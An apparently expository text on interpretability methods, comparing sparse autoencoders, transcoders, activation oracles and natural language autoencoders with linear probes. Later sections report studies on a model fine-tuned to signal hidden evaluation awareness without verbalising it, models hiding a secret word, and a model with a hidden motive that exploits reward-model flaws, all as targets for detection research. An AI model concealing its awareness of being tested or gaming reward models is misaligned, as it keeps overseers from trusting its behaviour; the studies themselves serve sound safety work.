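A linear probe can be trained with most of the losses discussed so far, but the objectives of two newer families of methods are harder to match. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and the training objective of a language model that describes activations depends on the text it writes. A single direction cannot reconstruct activations or write text. The nearest linear counterparts, principal components and the tuned lens, match only part of these objectives, so researchers have to separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture in other ways.

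### Two objectives in one probe

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values,

z = ReLU(Ux + c)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Vz + d. Each column of V is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. With the columns held to length one, training minimises the average of

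‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second favours codes that use few features. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest feature values.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features reconstruct it exactly with values of 1.2 and 1.6, and the third does so alone with a value of 2. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first two features and 0.20 for the third, so the loss, which doesn't use labels, is lower when only the third is active.

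Researchers use labels when they build a classifier on a sparse autoencoder's features. Kantamneni and colleagues rank the features by the absolute difference between their mean values on positive and negative training examples, then fit a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. In the resulting probe, reconstruction and sparsity determine the dictionary, a difference in means selects the features, and cross-entropy sets the weights. If the probe outperforms logistic regression on raw activations, the gain could come from any of these, or from the unlabelled text used to train the dictionary.

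Without the ReLU, the probe would be linear, because a weighted sum of linear functions is linear. Choosing a few features would then only limit which directions the probe could use. Any advantage must come from the ReLU's thresholds or from the limit on directions, which could reduce overfitting when labels are scarce or unreliable.

### Sparse features against strong baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes/no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their baselines on raw activations were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and multilayer networks, each with ten hyperparameter settings. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then with sparse-autoencoder probes added.

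With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. In these harder conditions, sparse probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but adding them never meaningfully improved the average test score.

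Validation scores were unreliable when the labels were partly wrong or the test prompts differed from the training prompts, so the team compared one sparse probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases. In one failure, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

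Bricken and colleagues had reported earlier, in 2024, that sparse probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset when the probes used each feature's maximum over all the tokens. Their baseline took the maximum of each activation entry in the same way. The comparison wasn't well matched, because a single entry of a raw activation has no particular meaning, so its maximum isn't very useful.

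Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. Sparse probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised the share to 19.6%, while the baselines still read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines included an attention probe, which also reads earlier tokens, so much of the dictionary's apparent benefit came from access to more tokens.

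These results don't settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful for other things, and Kantamneni and colleagues say their work is not a wholesale critique. They cite studies in which features helped remove bias from a classifier and stop a model writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. AxBench, however, found sparse-autoencoder features uncompetitive for both detection and steering.

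The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that their features can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. In a standard grammar dataset, one feature helped researchers notice ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled as correct. A classifier using only that feature also classified the mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did, perhaps because it had limited capacity to fit wrong labels. But the researchers could also find the labelling problem by examining where logistic regression disagreed with the dataset. The features' advantage was partly convenience, since public tools already provide descriptions of them.

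### Replacing the dictionary

A researcher can measure what the dictionary's training contributes by replacing the dictionary with a random one while keeping the feature selection and the classifier the same. The random dictionary should have the same number of features, with the same number active at a time.

This control matters because a 128-feature probe could do fairly well on an easy task even if the dictionary had learned nothing. In Gemma-2-9B's 3,584-dimensional activation space, the closest of 131,072 random directions to any given target has a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.08. But a weighted sum of the best 16 reaches about 0.27, and a weighted sum of the best 128 reaches about 0.56. These estimates ignore the ReLU and assume that activations vary equally in all directions.

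Another control trains the autoencoder with the same objective on activations from a randomly initialised copy of the language model. If the resulting features classify text or match written descriptions as well as features from the trained model do, those scores are weak evidence of what the trained model learned. Random networks still preserve much of the information in their inputs, as Alain and Bengio found with untrained image classifiers.

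Kantamneni and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to eight autoencoder designs published between 2023 and 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among the autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, the total number of features had little effect, but probes were better when more features were active at once. Sparsity, one of the two goals in training these autoencoders, therefore seems to make probes worse.

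### Transcoders: the input and the skip connection

Each layer of a transformer contains a feedforward block, a small network that processes each token separately. A sparse autoencoder can take the block's output and reconstruct it. A transcoder reconstructs that output from the block's input, so it has to approximate the block's computation.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a third design, the skip transcoder. If x is the block's input, its prediction is

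W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest feature values. The skip connection Sx models the linear part of the block's behaviour, and the features model the rest. All three designs minimise the squared error on the block's output. The table shows results for Pythia-160M with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time.

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
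| Reads | Block output | Block input | Block input |
| Skip connection | No | No | Yes |
| Detection score (%) | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Fuzzing score (%) | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Increase in the model's loss (%) | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |

For the first two scores, one language model describes each feature and then makes predictions from the descriptions. Detection measures whether it can tell which texts activate the feature, and fuzzing measures whether it can tell if the right words are highlighted. The last row shows how much worse Pythia predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the block's real output.

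Reading the input instead of the output accounts for most of the gain in interpretability: 8.5 of 10.7 points on detection and 10.8 of 11.8 on fuzzing. It also makes the reconstruction slightly more damaging to the model, but the skip connection more than offsets this. The two changes have largely separate benefits, which comparing only the first and last columns would not show.

The fourth combination, a sparse autoencoder with a skip connection, would be useless because S could copy the input straight to the output, leaving nothing for the features to reconstruct.

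*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* also fits classifiers to the features, with mixed results. On Pythia-160M, transcoders scored about one point higher than sparse autoencoders on average over six layers, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 5.6 if the layers are treated as blocks. The skip connection added another 1.9 points (−0.1 to 3.9). Skip transcoders scored 1.1 points higher than sparse autoencoders over seven layers of Llama 3.2 1B and 2.9 points lower over three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

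These classifiers also use activations from different sites, because transcoder features are computed from the block's input and autoencoder features from its output. Training ordinary linear probes at both sites would show how much of any difference between the classifiers was already present in the activations before the dictionary was applied.

A language model's true features are normally unknown, so none of these scores directly measures whether a dictionary is right. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoided this problem by using a network whose feedforward blocks combine known vectors, a few at a time. It trained both methods at two levels of sparsity and with two alternative ways of enforcing sparsity, using three seeds each. The transcoder was better on every metric in every configuration.

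The autoencoder probably did worse because many sparse codes rebuild the output about equally well, and its training objective, unlike predicting the output from the input, doesn't favour the code the block really uses. Limited capacity can't explain the weaker results, because the autoencoder's decoder could have represented the true dictionary exactly. The autoencoder also had the easier reconstruction task, since its input was the vector it had to rebuild.

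### Activations as input to a language model

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations from the original. The input is an ordinary written question plus one placeholder token for each activation. After the copy's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

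This gives every activation the same length as the vector it joins. It also discards the activation's original length, which a linear probe could use.

Training adjusts LoRA adapters to make the correct answer more likely. About 64,000 examples are questions about instructions given to the model, 336,000 are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and 600,000 are requests for the text just before or after the activations. The output is free text, but researchers can also compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to get a score.

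Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without question-and-answer labels. They train two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both are trained to reduce

‖h − R(text)‖²

where R is the reconstructor and h has length one. This is an autoencoder with written language in place of sparse features. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer produces discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

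A low reconstruction error does not require the text to be readable or true. Before reinforcement learning, the team trains both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. In early experiments without this warm start, some runs began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The autoencoders typically explain 30–40% of the variance in activations after the warm start and 60–80% once training is finished.

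Descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning. The rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be a reliable check on individual claims.

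Three controls would help explain why a decoder of this kind succeeds. The first is a linear probe for each question, trained on the same labels. The second is the same decoder trained on a different objective. The third is a decoder that gets the original text but no activations.

### A linear probe for each question

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) comes closest to the first control. It compares linear probes with oracles trained narrowly on a set of tasks about models' written reasoning. The oracles had billions more parameters and consistently matched the probes but never significantly outperformed them, so there is no sign that the larger decoder extracted anything on these tasks that a linear probe missed.

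An oracle is more attractive when labels are too scarce to train a probe. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then asked the oracle about each person's favourite food, sport and so on. Many answers applied to only three to five people, too few to train a linear probe. The oracles for open models got about 14% of the answers right, compared with 5% before oracle training. Probes reached 25% on a related dataset where they could be trained, but this is a weak benchmark because the datasets differ.

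The choice of metric can also hide what an oracle has learned. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, but an AUROC of 0.83. A probe with a tuned threshold would have had much higher accuracy for reasons unrelated to the information in the activations.

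In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared oracles and probes on the same labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer when it treats a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each method at the start of the assistant's turn. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely, using the average derivative of the later layers.

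| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle | Same query, oracle adapter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

None of the methods is reliable. Their ranking also means little, because Donnelly and colleagues used these same datasets to choose each method's best version from 10 probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts. The BBH scores may also reflect the wording of the prompts, since a prompt's first word predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

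The last column shows the same model and query without the oracle's training. The untrained model's median AUROC is 0.270 lower than the trained oracle's, but it is so far below 0.5 that reversing the scores would give 0.638, slightly more than the trained oracle. For this query, training may mainly have corrected the direction of the answers. When the untrained model also gets its own best readout, its median is 0.580 without any reversal, so the gain from training falls to 0.052.

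This still doesn't test linear probes trained on the oracle's question. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately built all the methods on the base model, without showing them the § labels. A probe trained on those labels would show whether the activations contain the answer in linear form.

### When the oracle can't name what a probe can find

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that the activations an oracle is trained on can make it lose the ability to report a concept. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked the oracles for the secret word.

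The questions, objective, architecture and settings were the same for every oracle. Only the model that supplied the training activations changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of that model. The results are for models fine-tuned only on the hinting game.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered (%) | Word or close associate recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
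| Model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| Model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

Training the oracle on a model with a different secret lowers exact recovery by 23 points, and training it on a model with the same secret lowers it by another 36. The problem was specific to the secret word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon".

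Linear probes could still identify the secret word from activations inside the oracle, far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that similar probes on the hinting models' own activations may have recognised the model instead of the concept, because they were trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models. The first row of the table gives better evidence, since an oracle trained on the original model could usually name the word.

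Removing the oracle's fine-tuned weights from layers 18 to 23 also made the secret word more likely in its answers. This suggests that training changed how the oracle used the information without erasing it, plausibly because the word left a trace in all the training activations, whatever the correct answer was, and the oracle could lower its loss by ignoring that trace. A linear probe trained to identify the word would instead lower its loss by using the trace.

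A wrong answer from an oracle is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent, and an oracle may not report a concept even when a probe detects it.

### The same decoder with different training

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on questions about instructions alone, on those plus classification, and on both plus text prediction. The full mixture scored highest in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. It also had the most examples, so the team repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each condition. Giving 60% of them to text prediction improved most scores, and using the full million examples raised scores further, so both variety and quantity helped.

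Other choices could matter just as much. On one test, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions scored 91% at its best learning rate and 65% at the next best. On a secret-word test, the same kind of oracle recovered 4.4% of the words when given every token's activation and 21.6% when given only the activation of the token that opens the assistant's turn. An oracle trained on the full mixture recovered 21% when given every token's activation, so choosing a better extraction site helped about as much as adding the extra training tasks.

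Bauer and colleagues changed the recipe one part at a time, keeping the number of training tokens fixed. On their benchmark, where zero is chance, replacing the questions about instructions with questions about how a model's reasoning would continue raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using text generated by the model itself for the text-prediction task raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection gave a score of 0.435. The new questions also came from the model's own reasoning, so the benefits of the two changes may overlap.

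All of these oracles learn by predicting words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a different objective by fine-tuning natural language autoencoders on questions and answers. They compared these with copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that first learned to reproduce the text before an activation, and with a copy that skipped this step.

Every oracle that started from an autoencoder beat the unprepared copy. But more reinforcement learning did not steadily improve the results, and the warm start alone sometimes worked better. Training oracles to reproduce the preceding text was often about as good and took less compute. But after two or three million examples, those oracles did not answer the question in one test and kept reproducing text.

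The gain over no preparation is therefore weak evidence for the reconstruction objective itself, since supervised summaries or text prediction can produce much of the same gain. Rewording a question also changed scores by up to ten points, so smaller differences are hard to trust.

### The text without the activations

A decoder may recover the original text from the activations and then answer questions by reading that text. Researchers call this text inversion. The answers could be right even if the decoder learned nothing about the model beyond what the model's input text already showed.

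To check for this, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the same objective but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this test only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They also point out that the copy has the same weights as the original model, so it could recompute the same activations from the text. Equal performance would make oracles unnecessary for monitoring, but an oracle could still show what a particular activation contains.

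Comparisons with a model that has no oracle training are less informative. On a test of explaining why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read one activation and 2.10 when it read 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered from the full text. But Qwen3-8B had no oracle training, so the result doesn't show how much of the oracle's advantage came from reading activations rather than from practice answering questions.

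A more direct test uses activations from identical tokens in different contexts, so different answers have to come from information that the activations carry from earlier text. Bauer and colleagues include this test in their benchmark and report substantial improvements on it. An oracle can't pass it by recognising the tokens alone, but could still pass by reconstructing the earlier text.

The same problem affects comparisons between whole interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned from synthetic documents about a fictional paper on flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and it exploited those flaws. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

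The team trained both tools on general text that didn't mention the fictional research. But the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the audited model, so its initial weights already contained knowledge of that research, unlike the sparse autoencoder's. A text-only decoder that began from the same copy would help show whether the natural language autoencoder got the motive from the activations or from its initial weights.
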